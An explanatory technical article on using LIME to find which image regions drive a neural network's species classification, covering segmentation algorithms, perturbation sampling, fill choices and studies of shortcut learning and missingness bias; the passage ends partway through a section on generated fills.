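# Using LIME to see which image regions drive a neural network's species classification

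## What a species classifier does and what LIME explains

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, explains individual predictions of a machine-learning model. Given a photograph and the species name a neural network assigns to it, LIME produces a heat map showing which regions of the photograph raised the network's score for that species and which lowered it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method for any kind of classifier, including those for text and images. Biologists use it to check whether a network identifies an animal, plant or fungus from the organism itself or from something else in the frame. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's many variants, counts it among the most prominent methods of its type and also lists problems with its fidelity and stability.

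### From pixels to species scores

A species classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one number, usually a probability, for each species on a fixed list. The number for one species and one image is the class score.

The convolutional neural network has long been the standard design for such programs. Its input is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the amounts of red, green and blue. ResNet-50, a widely used example, takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers.

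The network processes this grid with filters, which are small blocks of weights. A filter that covers three pixels by three, with one weight per colour at each pixel, has 27 weights. At each position in the picture, the network multiplies these weights by the 27 values beneath them and adds up the products. A large sum means that the patch resembles the filter's pattern. The network usually sets negative sums to zero. The results form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the pattern occurs. The weights are the same at every position, so an edge produces the same response in a corner as in the middle. Pucci (2025) calls these two built-in assumptions locality and shift-invariance, and credits them with making convolutional networks so effective at classifying images.

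One layer may hold hundreds of filters, and the next layer's filters run over the resulting feature maps instead of the raw pixels. Pooling shrinks the maps by replacing each small block of values, often two by two, with its largest value or its average. After several rounds of filtering and pooling, a single value depends on a large part of the photograph. *Trustworthy deep learning framework for the detection of abnormalities*, a study of shoulder X-rays, explains that the early filters usually respond to colours and edges and the last ones to more complex features. In a wildlife classifier, a complex feature might be part of the animal, such as a striped flank, or part of the background, such as a clump of reeds.

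A last round of pooling averages each remaining map down to one number. ResNet-50 has 2,048 numbers at this point, and most of the information about where things were in the picture is gone. The final layer computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each species. If s_c is the sum for species c, the usual conversion to a probability is the softmax function:

p(c) = exp(s_c) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

where k runs over all the species on the list. The probabilities add up to one. A species' class score can therefore rise for two reasons: the picture contains more evidence for that species, or it contains less evidence for a rival.

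Training sets all the network's weights. Developers feed the network labelled photographs, and an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly to make the correct label more probable. Apart from the label, the network gets no guidance about which parts of an image to use, as *A deep active learning system for species identification and counting* (2019) points out about classifiers for camera traps (fixed cameras triggered by an animal's movement). If a patch of background helps to predict the label, the network will learn to use it as readily as the animal's coat.

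### The models in use in 2026

Some species classifiers now use vision transformers instead of convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and relates every patch to every other through a calculation called self-attention, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood. Google's SpeciesNet, which covers 2,498 categories of animal in camera-trap pictures, is still convolutional, according to *Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026), and Google lists its architecture as EfficientNet V2 M. DeepFaune, a classifier of European wildlife from a French consortium, uses a vision transformer, and its latest release builds on a general-purpose one called DINOv3, according to *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026). *DeepForestVisionV2* (2026) adapts the same DINOv3 family to African forests. The plant identifier Pl@ntNet, which covers more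 than 50,000 species, runs on the older DINOv2, according to *Unlocking Zero-Shot Plant Segmentation* (2025).

Many camera-trap systems use a detector such as MegaDetector to find the animal, then give the classifier only that part of the picture. This removes much of the background, though seldom all of it. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) enlarged each detection box by half to keep some context.

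Jeon and colleagues used BioCLIP 2, which converts the photograph into one list of numbers and each candidate name into another, then picks the name that matches best. It has no fixed list of species built into a final layer, and it can do this for more than 800,000 species. General vision-language models answer in words instead. *RealBirdID* (2026), for instance, asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, "What is the species of this bird?" Vision-language models small enough to run on a field device are much less accurate than the specialists. In *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?*, Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues (2026) tested four on clear photographs of 96 species. The best was 56.5% accurate, against 89.7% for the original BioCLIP.

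LIME works with all of these because it only needs to submit altered photographs and get a number back for each. It doesn't use filters, attention or gradients. If a model returns only a name, the user can score the answer 1 if it is the species in question and 0 if it is not. Ribeiro and colleagues allow for this yes-or-no score in their definition, although it carries less information than a probability.

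### Why a good test result can hide a shortcut

Developers normally test a classifier on labelled photographs that they kept out of training. The share it classifies correctly, called its held-out accuracy, is a fair guide to its performance on similar photographs, but developers can learn little from it about which features produced the right answers.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on a toy problem, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: going by shape, going by position, or counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules correctly classify held-out pictures with the same layout, so testing on such pictures cannot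 show which rule the network uses. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes around, the network did no better than guessing, which showed that it had used position.

Position in this example is a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but is not part of what defines the class. For species, the background is an obvious candidate. A fixed camera photographs the same trees and slope for months, so if foxes pass it often and badgers rarely, the slope predicts "fox". Randomly dividing the pictures puts that slope in both the training set and the test set, so a classifier that has learned to use the slope scores well on both. Fergus notes that tests at the training cameras overstate accuracy at new ones for this reason, and *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) found no earlier camera-trap study that had reported results for unseen locations.

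In *How many labels do you need?*, Saleh and Rahimi Azghadi (2026) trained a ResNet-50 to separate pictures of the Great Barrier Reef with fish from empty ones. They found that its internal features grouped the pictures strongly by reef site (0.62 on a scale from −1 to 1) and only weakly by whether they contained fish (0.17).

### Kinds of explanation

Methods such as LIME offer a different kind of evidence from accuracy. *Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis* (Bent, Houliston and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual vocabulary for them. An explanation is post hoc if it comes from a separate procedure run on a finished model. The alternative is to use a model simple enough to follow directly, such as a short decision tree, but such models are rarely an option for photographs. A local explanation concerns one prediction for one image, while a global explanation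 describes a pattern over many, such as how often the important regions fall on the animal across a test set.

An attribution method scores parts of the input by how much they contributed to the prediction. LIME is a model-agnostic attribution method, meaning that it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. Other attribution methods, such as Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, need access to the inside of the network. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, weights each by how strongly the class score responds to it, and adds them into one coarse heat map. *Artificial Intelligence and Citizen Science as a Tool for Global Mosquito Surveillance* applies Grad-CAM to photographs of mosquito larvae. Integrated gradients starts from a neutral picture, often black, changes it step by step into the real photograph, and adds up each pixel's effect on the class score along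 the way. The result can depend on the starting picture.

Bent and colleagues also distinguish a heat map's plausibility, which is how right it looks to a person, from its faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the classifier actually used. A map that neatly outlines a whale is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the classifier relied on the water. A map can also be faithful without being plausible. *Deep learning image analysis for filamentous fungi taxonomic classification* applied LIME to a network that classifies fungi, and some of the maps highlighted the growth medium and the rim of the Petri dish, features no mycologist would choose. Those maps might still be faithful, since the rim's appearance depends on how the dish lay when it was photographed.

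### The problem LIME addresses

Ribeiro and colleagues begin by asking when a person should trust a classifier enough to act on one prediction, and when to trust it enough to put the whole model into use. They argue that held-out accuracy is a poor basis for deciding whether to use the model. Their main example is a text classifier that separates newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity.

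The classifier labeled 94.0% of held-out posts correctly, but LIME's explanations put weight on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues then collected web pages on the same two subjects, and on these the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%. A second version, trained after they had removed many of the misleading features by hand, did worse on the held-out posts (88.6%) and better on the web pages (69.0%). Anyone choosing between the two by held-out accuracy would therefore have picked the version that did worse on the web pages. In the same paper, they also deliberately trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow.

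### What LIME computes

LIME's answer is to imitate the classifier with something much simpler, and to ask for a good imitation only in the neighbourhood of one photograph. The general objective is:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

The symbols stand for the following:

- x is the photograph, and ξ(x) is the explanation of its prediction.
- f is the classifier, reduced to its class score for a single species. A different species needs a separate explanation.
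- g is a candidate for the simple model, which goes by the name of surrogate model. Its input is a row of ones and zeros, one for each region of the photograph: 1 if the region is visible, 0 if something covers it.
- G is the family of simple models under consideration. For images this is normally the family of linear models, which give each region one weight and add up the weights of the visible regions.
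- π_x measures how close an altered copy of the photograph is to the original, so that close copies count for more.
- L measures how badly g reproduces the scores of f on the altered copies, taking that closeness into account.
- Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For a linear model it can be the number of regions with a weight other than zero.

"Argmin" means the g that makes the total smallest. Lowering one term can raise the other, since a surrogate with two hundred weights may match the classifier more closely than one with ten but is much harder for a person to understand.

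Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photograph of a fox has three regions and the best surrogate is 0.05 + 0.60 × body + 0.30 × snow + 0 × tree. With everything visible, the surrogate gives 0.95. Covering the snow lowers this to 0.65, and covering the tree changes nothing. The heat map displays the coefficients 0.60, 0.30 and 0. They apply only to this photograph. In another picture of a fox, the coefficient for snow might be near zero.

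LIME first divides the photograph into superpixels, which are regions of similar neighbouring pixels. It then makes many copies of the photograph, each with a random selection of regions hidden, and records the classifier's class score for each copy. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original, fits the linear surrogate to the weighted scores, and draws the coefficients over the photograph.

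Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that some limits follow from the objective, whatever the settings. The surrogate can represent only the effects of regions being present or absent. They give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", which no region can explain because the tint covers them all equally. A fish classifier that relied on the green cast of murky water would pose the same difficulty. A linear surrogate also can't represent combinations of regions. If the score jumps only when head and flank are both visible, no sum of separate weights will reproduce the jump. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered copies and reporting the result with the explanation.

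Using explanations of single predictions to understand the whole model is harder for photographs than for text. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues' extension, SP-LIME, selects a small set of explanations that together cover the most important words. This works because a word is the same feature in every document. Region 14 of one photograph does not correspond to region 14 of the next, so a program would first have to recognise, perhaps from their colours, that a region in each photograph shows snow. Ribeiro and colleagues left this problem open in 2016.

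## Dividing the photograph into regions

The way LIME divides a photograph into regions limits what the heat map can show, because each region gets only one coefficient. If a region contains both a bird's foot and the branch under it, the map cannot show which of the two raised the class score.

Using single pixels would avoid mixed regions, but a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176. The surrogate model would need a coefficient for each one, and LIME would have to submit tens of thousands of perturbed images to estimate them. It typically submits 1,000, according to Lindl, Chaves and Garreau's *Inpainting Insights* (2026). Hiding one pixel also has no noticeable effect on the class score, as Keak points out in *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Post-Hoc Visual Explainability Methods for Image Classification* (2026), because a prediction usually depends on many pixels together. The resulting map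 would also be hard to read. People describe pictures by their shapes and objects, according to *Image Segmentation*, the guide to the LIME library VisuaLIME.

### Four segmentation algorithms

LIME software usually uses segmentation algorithms from scikit-image, an open-source image library. The four common ones group pixels by colour or brightness and by position, without recognising objects. Region borders therefore fall where the colour changes, which may not be at the edge of the animal.

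LIME divides the photograph with the quickshift algorithm by default, according to *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021). Quickshift treats each pixel as a point in five-dimensional space, with three dimensions for colour and two for position. It estimates the density of points around each pixel, then links the pixel to the nearest one with a higher density. Following these links leads to a local peak of density, or mode, and all the pixels that lead to the same peak form a region. VLFeat's *Quick shift superpixels* explains the three main settings. The kernel size is the width of the neighbourhood used to estimate density, the maximum distance is the longest link allowed, and the ratio sets the importance of colour relative to position. Users cannot set the number of regions directly.

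SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering) uses the same five dimensions but starts from a target number of regions, k. It places k centres on an even grid, S = √(N/k) pixels apart, where N is the number of pixels. For 100 regions in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, S is about 22. SLIC shifts each centre slightly so that it doesn't sit on an edge, then assigns every pixel to the nearest centre in its neighbourhood. "Nearest" refers to a combined distance:

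D = √(d_c² + m² (d_s / S)²)

Here d_c is the difference in colour, d_s is the distance in the picture, and m is the compactness. A high m gives nearly square regions, while a low m gives regions that follow the colours more closely. SLIC then moves each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels and repeats the assignment until the centres hardly move. Finally, it joins any stray pixels to a neighbouring region.

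Felzenszwalb's method starts with each pixel as its own region, then merges two neighbouring regions if the colour difference across their border is small compared with the differences already inside them. The scale setting controls how readily regions merge. Region size also depends heavily on local contrast, so a clear sky can become one region while a patch of leaves becomes dozens.

Compact watershed works on a greyscale image in which edges are bright. It treats the image as a landscape with the edges as ridges, floods it from starting points called markers, and draws a border wherever two pools meet. The compactness setting makes it harder for a pool to reach distant pixels, which makes the regions more regular in shape.

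scikit-image's *Comparison of segmentation and superpixel algorithms* applies all four to the same portrait of an astronaut:

| Algorithm | Main settings | To get larger regions | Regions in the portrait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | kernel size, maximum distance, ratio | raise kernel size or maximum distance | 695 |
| SLIC | number of regions, compactness | lower the number | 196 |
| Felzenszwalb | scale, minimum size | raise the scale | 194 |
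| Compact watershed | markers, compactness | lower the number of markers | 256 |

These counts depend as much on the settings as on the algorithms. The quickshift example uses a maximum distance of 6, while LIME's usual settings (kernel size 4, maximum distance 200, ratio 0.2) can give fewer than 100 regions.

Keak varied the number of SLIC regions on a photograph of a golden retriever. With 30 regions, some in the middle contained both dog and road, and LIME marked the whole of each as evidence for "golden retriever". With 100, the ears, eyes and mouth were in different regions. With 200, the regions were so small that Keak found it difficult to connect the top five with the dog. Keak judged by eye that 50 to 150 regions worked best for photographs in which one object usually fills much of the frame. At that setting, a distant deer in a camera-trap picture might fit inside a single region.

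### What goes wrong in species photographs

Camouflage can make even small regions mix animal and background, as Keak's 30 regions do. If a nightjar's plumage matches the leaf litter, no colour border separates them, and a region may include some of each. *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) lists other difficult cases, including undergrowth full of similar colours, objects partly hidden behind others, and zebra stripes. The stripes create strong borders inside the animal, which don't help separate it from the grass.

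Small features can also be hard to isolate. With 100 regions in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the average region has about 500 pixels. A wing bar 4 pixels wide and 25 long has only 100, so it normally shares a region with the feathers around it. The map can then show that this part of the wing matters, but not that the bar does. A thin beak against the sky can be more misleading, because its region may be mostly sky, and a classifier that relies on the beak will then appear to rely on the background. If a border between regions splits a feature, each part gets only some of the weight.

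A uniform background can instead form one huge region. Its coefficient may show that the background matters, but not whether the reason is the snow, a fence post or the date printed in the corner. Very unequal regions also distort LIME's measure of closeness, which normally depends on how many regions are hidden. Hiding the whole sky then counts as the same amount of change as hiding an eye. VisuaLIME's guide warns of this problem with Felzenszwalb's method and recommends comparing the complete images instead.

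Even a region that seems to fit its object may miss the edge. Lindl and colleagues show a quickshift region that covers three rose hips except for a thin rim. When they used a generative model to fill the region with plausible background, the model reconstructed the rose hips from the rim. When they first widened the region by 8 pixels, the rose hips disappeared and the class score fell sharply. Without the widening, LIME would have underestimated how much the rose hips mattered.

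### Comparing the algorithms on biological images

In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) tested how much the choice of algorithm matters. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise malaria in images of blood cells, and it classified 96.4% of the test images correctly. They then took 100 images of infected cells, each with a single visible sign of the parasite. The network recognised 85 of these as infected.

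Schallner and colleagues compared LIME's most important region in each of the 85 images with a reference area that people had marked by hand. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the area the two share by the total area they cover, so 1 means a perfect match. Compact watershed had the highest average, 0.98, followed by SLIC at 0.96 and Felzenszwalb's method at 0.86. Quickshift with LIME's default settings averaged only 0.52.

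The comparison put quickshift at a disadvantage because Schallner and colleagues had tuned only the other algorithms to maximise this score. When they tuned quickshift the same way, its score rose to 0.89, so most of its deficit came from the settings. In addition, the score measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Malaria parasites are small, compact spots, so small, compact regions suit them. Schallner and colleagues expect compact watershed to do worse on large, uneven features, and think Felzenszwalb's method might do best there. They planned a second test on photographs of tobacco plants, but abandoned it because the classifier reached only 50% accuracy on the test images. The ranking therefore comes from microscope images alone. It doesn't hold for sonar, according to *Underwater SONAR Image Classification and Analysis using LIME-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024),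 where quickshift and SLIC produced similar maps but quickshift's covered more of the target.

### A shortcut that superpixels obscured

Agreement with a human outline is of little use for finding a shortcut, since the outline excludes it. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) studied a known shortcut, using scanned documents rather than images of organisms. Their collection, RVL-CDIP, has 400,000 pages in 16 categories, and many pages carry an identification code that gives away the category. Earlier studies had found that classifiers use these codes and lose a good deal of accuracy when the codes are covered.

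Telnoff and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the collection and explained its predictions for three similar-looking categories, invoices, budgets and forms. They compared quickshift and SLIC with rectangular grids and with boxes that text-recognition software had drawn around the writing. They blacked out hidden regions and varied the number of perturbed images from 100 to 8,000.

| Regions | Agreement between runs | Fit of the surrogate (R²) | Insertion | Deletion |
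|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Grid of 4 by 4 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |

The agreement column compares how repeated runs rank the regions, with 1 for identical rankings. R² is 1 if the surrogate reproduces the classifier's scores exactly. The insertion test starts with a black image, restores the regions from most to least important and averages the class score along the way, so a higher value is better. The deletion test blacks out the regions of the full image in the same order, so a lower value is better. Quickshift's low values on both tests suggest that the score dropped sharply as soon as a few black fragments appeared, wherever they were.

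The most repeatable maps came from the 4 by 4 grid, which ignores the text but has only 16 regions, and fewer coefficients are easier to estimate. Matching regions to the structure of a page therefore can't be the only reason for the better results, though it is the one given by Telnoff and colleagues. When they combined the text boxes with a fine 30 by 10 grid, agreement between runs fell to 0.62, below SLIC.

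Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 pages by hand to see how LIME ranked the shortcut, an identification code. When the regions were text boxes, LIME ranked the code as the most important region on 15 pages. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions on only 5 of those 15. On the other 10, its average rank was about 39, so an analyst looking at the strongest few regions would have missed it. The code was small, and SLIC had merged it with the blank paper around it. An analyst could miss a camera name printed along the edge of a wildlife photograph for the same reason.

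### Outlines by hand and from segmentation models

LIMEcraft, a tool by Hryniewska and colleagues, lets users draw or upload the outline of an object. It then divides the inside and the outside separately with k-means, the clustering method behind SLIC, so no region crosses the outline. Users choose how many regions each side gets. For a bird among reeds, they could choose thirty small regions for the body and ten large ones for the reeds.

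Hryniewska and colleagues asked 20 people to try LIMEcraft and ordinary LIME on five photographs. On average, they rated LIMEcraft higher on every question, with some of the largest differences on how well the borders fitted. They disagreed on whether they would use it again. The ratings don't show whether LIMEcraft's maps are more faithful. The researchers also warn that people won't mark something they don't expect to matter. A biologist looking for shortcuts should therefore outline the feeder, the ear tag and the caption as well as the animal, and leave enough regions outside these outlines to catch anything else.

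Outlining regions by hand in hundreds of photographs takes a long time, but segmentation models can do much of the outlining. The best known is Segment Anything (SAM), trained on a very large image collection to outline almost any kind of object. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) uses SAM in a variant of LIME called DSEG-LIME. SAM outlines everything it can find, and the program then discards outlines smaller than 500 pixels, keeps the largest of any that overlap, and assigns leftover areas to the nearest region. After a first run of LIME, the program can split the most important regions into their parts and run LIME again. For a horse-zebra cross that the classifier labelled "zebra", the first run highlighted the whole animal and the second highlighted the striped areas.

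Knab and colleagues compared SAM's regions with those of the four older algorithms on 100 images, many of them of animals. They adjusted the older algorithms to give similar numbers of regions, averaging about 21 per image. In one test, they removed the regions LIME had highlighted, at most three per image, and checked whether the prediction changed. With SAM's regions, it changed in 72 of the 100 images, which is compatible with the classifier having needed the highlighted parts. It changed in 44 images with Watershed, 43 with Felzenszwalb's method, 39 with SLIC and 33 with quickshift.

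Part of this lead may come from size, since SAM's highlighted regions covered about 17% of the picture and the other methods' regions covered 12 to 15%. The lead also depended on the classifier. With a different network, ConvNeXt, SAM's regions passed in 67 images and SLIC's in 64. When Knab and colleagues kept only the highlighted regions and removed the rest, watershed did slightly better than SAM on the original network (79 against 77). The 87 people in their user study clearly preferred SAM's maps, rating them 4.2 out of 5 on average, against 2.0 for quickshift, but these ratings again measure plausibility.

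SAM can fail on a photograph that an older algorithm handles. Knab and colleagues show a hermit crab on sand for which SAM returned the whole image as one region, while SLIC divided it well enough for LIME to produce a map. The 500-pixel minimum can also hide small features. It equals a square of about 22 by 22 pixels, which is large enough to contain a beak or a printed code, so a lower minimum is better when looking for details of that size.

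Ecologists have begun to use such outlines too. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) applies refined SAM outlines to drone images and replaces either the objects or their background with generated content. Lindl and colleagues consider that the approach requires too many resources to use on a large scale.

### Choosing a segmentation

No segmentation algorithm does best on every kind of picture, so it is sensible to run LIME with at least two segmentations of the same photograph and compare the results for the animal and the background. The segmentations should be likely to fail in different ways. One good pair is SLIC with about 100 regions and an outline of the animal, drawn by hand or by SAM, with several regions inside the outline and several outside.

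For each segmentation, the user adds up the coefficients separately for regions on the animal, regions on the background and regions that contain both. These totals are comparable even if the numbers of regions differ, because in a linear surrogate the total for the animal is the estimated effect of hiding all of it. In an invented example, SLIC gives 0.55 for the animal, 0.10 for the background and 0.25 for mixed regions, while the outline gives 0.60 for the animal and 0.30 for the background, with no mixed regions. Most of the mixed weight then seems to belong to the background, and the SLIC map alone would have made the classifier look less dependent on it.

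If one segmentation produces a map that favours the animal and another produces one that favours the background, the maps don't establish which drove the classification of that photograph, even if one of them looks convincing. It helps to choose the segmentation algorithms and their settings beforehand on a few representative photographs, judging only how well the regions fit, and then use them for all the others. This avoids picking whichever map is more flattering.

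## Hiding regions and querying the classifier

After dividing the photograph into regions, LIME randomly keeps or hides each one with equal probability, covering the hidden regions with a fill. This produces one perturbed image. By default, LIME makes 1,000 of these images, submits each to the classifier and records the class scores. The classifier scores all its species at once, so LIME can use the same images to explain several of them. The Python package LIME explains the five highest-scoring species by default, so comparing the map for "fox" with the map for "badger" takes little extra computation.

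With 1,000 images, each region is visible in about 500 and hidden in the rest. The other regions vary at random in both groups, so their effects roughly cancel out when LIME compares the groups.

### Half the photograph is usually missing

Because LIME tosses a fair coin to decide whether to hide each region, nearly every perturbed image lacks about half the photograph. In the experiments in *What does LIME really see in images?*, LIME's usual segmentation produced about 60 regions per photograph. With that many regions, LIME hides 60 × ½ = 30 on average, with a standard deviation of √(60 × ½ × ½), or about 3.9. About 97% of the images therefore have between 22 and 38 hidden regions. Only about 7 in 1,000 have 20 or fewer, and the chance of 10 or fewer is about one in 12 million. LIME is meant to approximate the classifier's behaviour near the original photograph, but almost none of its images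 resemble it. LIME gives more weight to the images closest to the original, but weighting can't make up for the lack of close ones.

If the classifier fails once half the picture is hidden, nearly all the class scores are close to zero, and LIME has little variation from which to estimate the regions' effects. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a photograph that a classifier labelled "hyena" with a probability of 99.46%. With 50 regions, the scores varied enough for a clear map. With 200, they bunched together, and LIME's coefficients became tiny and almost equal. One reason is that the hidden share varies less when there are more regions. Its standard deviation is 7 percentage points with 50 regions and 3.5 with 200.

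Rashid and colleagues' remedy is stratified sampling. For each perturbed image, the program first draws a number q at random between 0 and 1, then shows each region with probability q. Every count of visible regions, from none to all, becomes equally likely. With 60 regions, about 180 of 1,000 images now have 10 or fewer hidden. To correct for this oversampling, the program multiplies the weight of an image with i of its k regions visible by:

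(k + 1) × C(k, i) / 2^k

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i regions out of k.

A comparison of the two kinds of sampling used 150 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures that includes many animals. Stratified sampling produced a wider range of class scores and more distinct coefficients, and on average the surrogate fitted better. Where ordinary sampling already gave varied scores, the two methods produced similar maps.

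But more distinct coefficients aren't necessarily more faithful, and the correction cancels much of what the sampling adds. With 60 regions, it gives an image with 10 hidden regions about 1.6 million times less weight than one with 30. Given enough images, the corrected method should produce the same coefficients as ordinary LIME. Rashid and colleagues mention weighting all the counts equally as an alternative, but did not test it. For a photograph like the hyena, using fewer regions is a simpler first step.

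### Choosing what to put in the gap

A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so LIME has to fill the hidden regions with something. By default, the Python package fills each region with its own mean colour. Users can set another colour, though the documentation's entry for this setting is only a "TODO" placeholder. The R version from tidymodels fills hidden regions with grey, so two people who report using LIME's default settings may have used different fills.

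A good fill removes the evidence in a region without adding new evidence. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) tested four fills on 1,000 bird photographs. They replaced the whole bird in each photograph and counted how often Inception-v3, a convolutional network, still gave the right label.

| Fill in place of the bird | Correctly classified |
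|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Blur leaves the bird's colours and rough shape, and grey leaves its silhouette. In a separate set of 2,000 photographs, blurring the entire picture still left an average class score of 0.32. Random noise gave the lowest accuracy, but it isn't necessarily the best fill, because it may also disrupt the classifier's use of the surroundings. Accuracy with generated background was 8.9%, far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In some of those photographs the classifier may have inferred the species from the habitat, and in others the outline may have missed part of the bird.

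LIME's default, the mean-colour fill, was not among the four. A photograph of an indigo bunting, a bright blue songbird, suggests how this default can fail. Rashid and colleagues found that most of the perturbed images kept a high class score with the mean-colour fill, whereas a black fill gave scores across the whole range. The mean-colour fill turns the blue bird into blue patches, which may still have enough of the right colour for the classifier to recognise the species.

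### Why snow can disappear from the map

The mean colour of a patch of snow is the colour of snow. Filling the patch with it changes almost nothing, so the class score hardly moves, even if the classifier depends on snow. The same applies to clear sky and calm water. *What does LIME really see in images?* derives this from a simplified formula for the coefficient of region j, which holds when LIME gives all the perturbed images about the same weight:

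β_j = 2 × (E[f | region j visible] − E[f])

f is the class score, and E stands for its average over the perturbed images. Since the region is visible half the time, the coefficient equals the average score with the region visible minus the average with it hidden. If the fill looks like the original region, the two averages are nearly the same and the coefficient is near zero.

The coefficient is easy to calculate if the classifier's score is a weighted sum of pixel values. It is the sum, over the region's pixels, of each pixel's weight times the difference between its original value and its fill. Suppose a snow region has 500 pixels with an average brightness of 0.9, and each pixel adds 0.001 times its brightness to the score for "fox". The snow then contributes 0.45 to the score. The coefficient is 0.45 with a black fill, but zero with a mean-colour fill, because that fill leaves the region's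 total brightness unchanged.

A near-zero coefficient for a uniform region is not evidence that the classifier ignores it. The map might highlight a fox and leave the snow around it blank, as a biologist would hope, even if the classifier relies on the snow.

The animal can vanish from the map in the same way. In *A comparison of methods for generation of perturbed samples for LIME*, Chaves searched thousands of ImageNet photographs for cases where the mean-colour fill hid too little, and collected 12 in which LIME missed the most important regions. They include an otter, an oystercatcher, a magpie and a tarantula. The tarantula fitted inside one dark region, and filling only that region with its mean colour left a dark spider-shaped patch. The classifier still had "tarantula" among its top five answers. When Chaves filled the region with the average colour of its neighbours instead, no spider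 remained in the top five.

The best automatic fills among the seven alternatives gave good maps for 11 of the 12 photographs. One of them uses the median of the neighbouring regions' mean colours. This fill did about as well as the default on 500 ordinary photographs, so its advantage seems limited to the difficult cases.

Filling a region with the colour of its neighbours helps when an animal stands out from its surroundings, but it is no use for hiding the surroundings themselves. A patch of snow is mostly surrounded by more snow, so testing it requires a fill that contrasts with it. No single colour contrasts with every region, since black barely hides a crow and white barely hides snow.

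A contrasting fill also adds sharp edges that were not in the photograph. Agarwal and Nguyen moved a grey square across 1,000 photographs and found that the class score changed by 0.09 on average while the square was outside the box marking the object. When a generative model filled the square instead, the average change was 0.04. They attribute the difference to the grey square's unnatural look, but some of it could arise because the model also restores any background features the classifier relied on.

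### How black patches mislead a convolutional network

Photographs with half their regions painted over are unlike anything in the usual training data. A network's filters respond to the borders of a painted patch as they do to any other edge, and ordinary training doesn't teach the network to ignore them. Jain, Salman and colleagues call the resulting distortion missingness bias (*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, 2022).

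They compared a ResNet-50 with a small vision transformer on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, removing more and more squares of 16 by 16 pixels. They painted the squares black for the ResNet-50 but left them out of the calculation for the transformer, which can work on any number of patches because each is labelled with its position.

The ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few irrelevant classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". They changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues removed the least relevant squares first. Once a quarter of the picture was missing, most of the new predictions had little to do with the original ones. The transformer usually kept its prediction or changed it to a related one, in one example from "flatworm" to "sea slug".

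Jain and colleagues then ran LIME on both networks with eight fills: black, white and six strong colours. For the ResNet-50, the top regions under different colours agreed hardly more often than random choices. The transformer's maps agreed perfectly, but only because its patches were left out instead of filled. They also removed the regions that LIME ranked highest and checked whether the prediction changed. This changed the ResNet-50's prediction no more often than removing random regions did, but it changed the transformer's clearly more often.

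These results may overstate the problem for ordinary use of LIME. Jain and colleagues did not test filling a region with its own mean colour, which is less harsh than the eight colours. Their ResNet-50 had also been trained only on cropped and mirrored photographs. When they retrained it with half the squares blacked out at random, the bias shrank and its LIME maps outperformed random ones. But the retrained network is a different classifier, so its maps don't necessarily apply to the one already in use. A team still building its classifier could include partly blacked-out images in training.

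For species classifiers built on vision transformers, such as the current DeepFaune, leaving out patches is worth considering. This requires access to the model's code, so LIME is no longer model-agnostic. Superpixels don't line up with the square patches, so Jain and colleagues dropped every patch that a hidden region touched, which removes slightly more than intended. Even with black squares, the transformer showed much less bias than the ResNet-50.

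### Generated fills: LIME-G and LILI

Inpainting models, which complete the missing parts of a picture, offer another way to avoid unnatural patches. Agarwal and Nguyen used one called DeepFill in place of LIME's fill, and named the resulting method LIME-G. They first tested a grey fill by making 500 perturbed images of each of 200 photographs. For about 20.5% of these images, the classifier's top answer was "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a fungus). With generated fills, the top answers were spread almost evenly over the classes.

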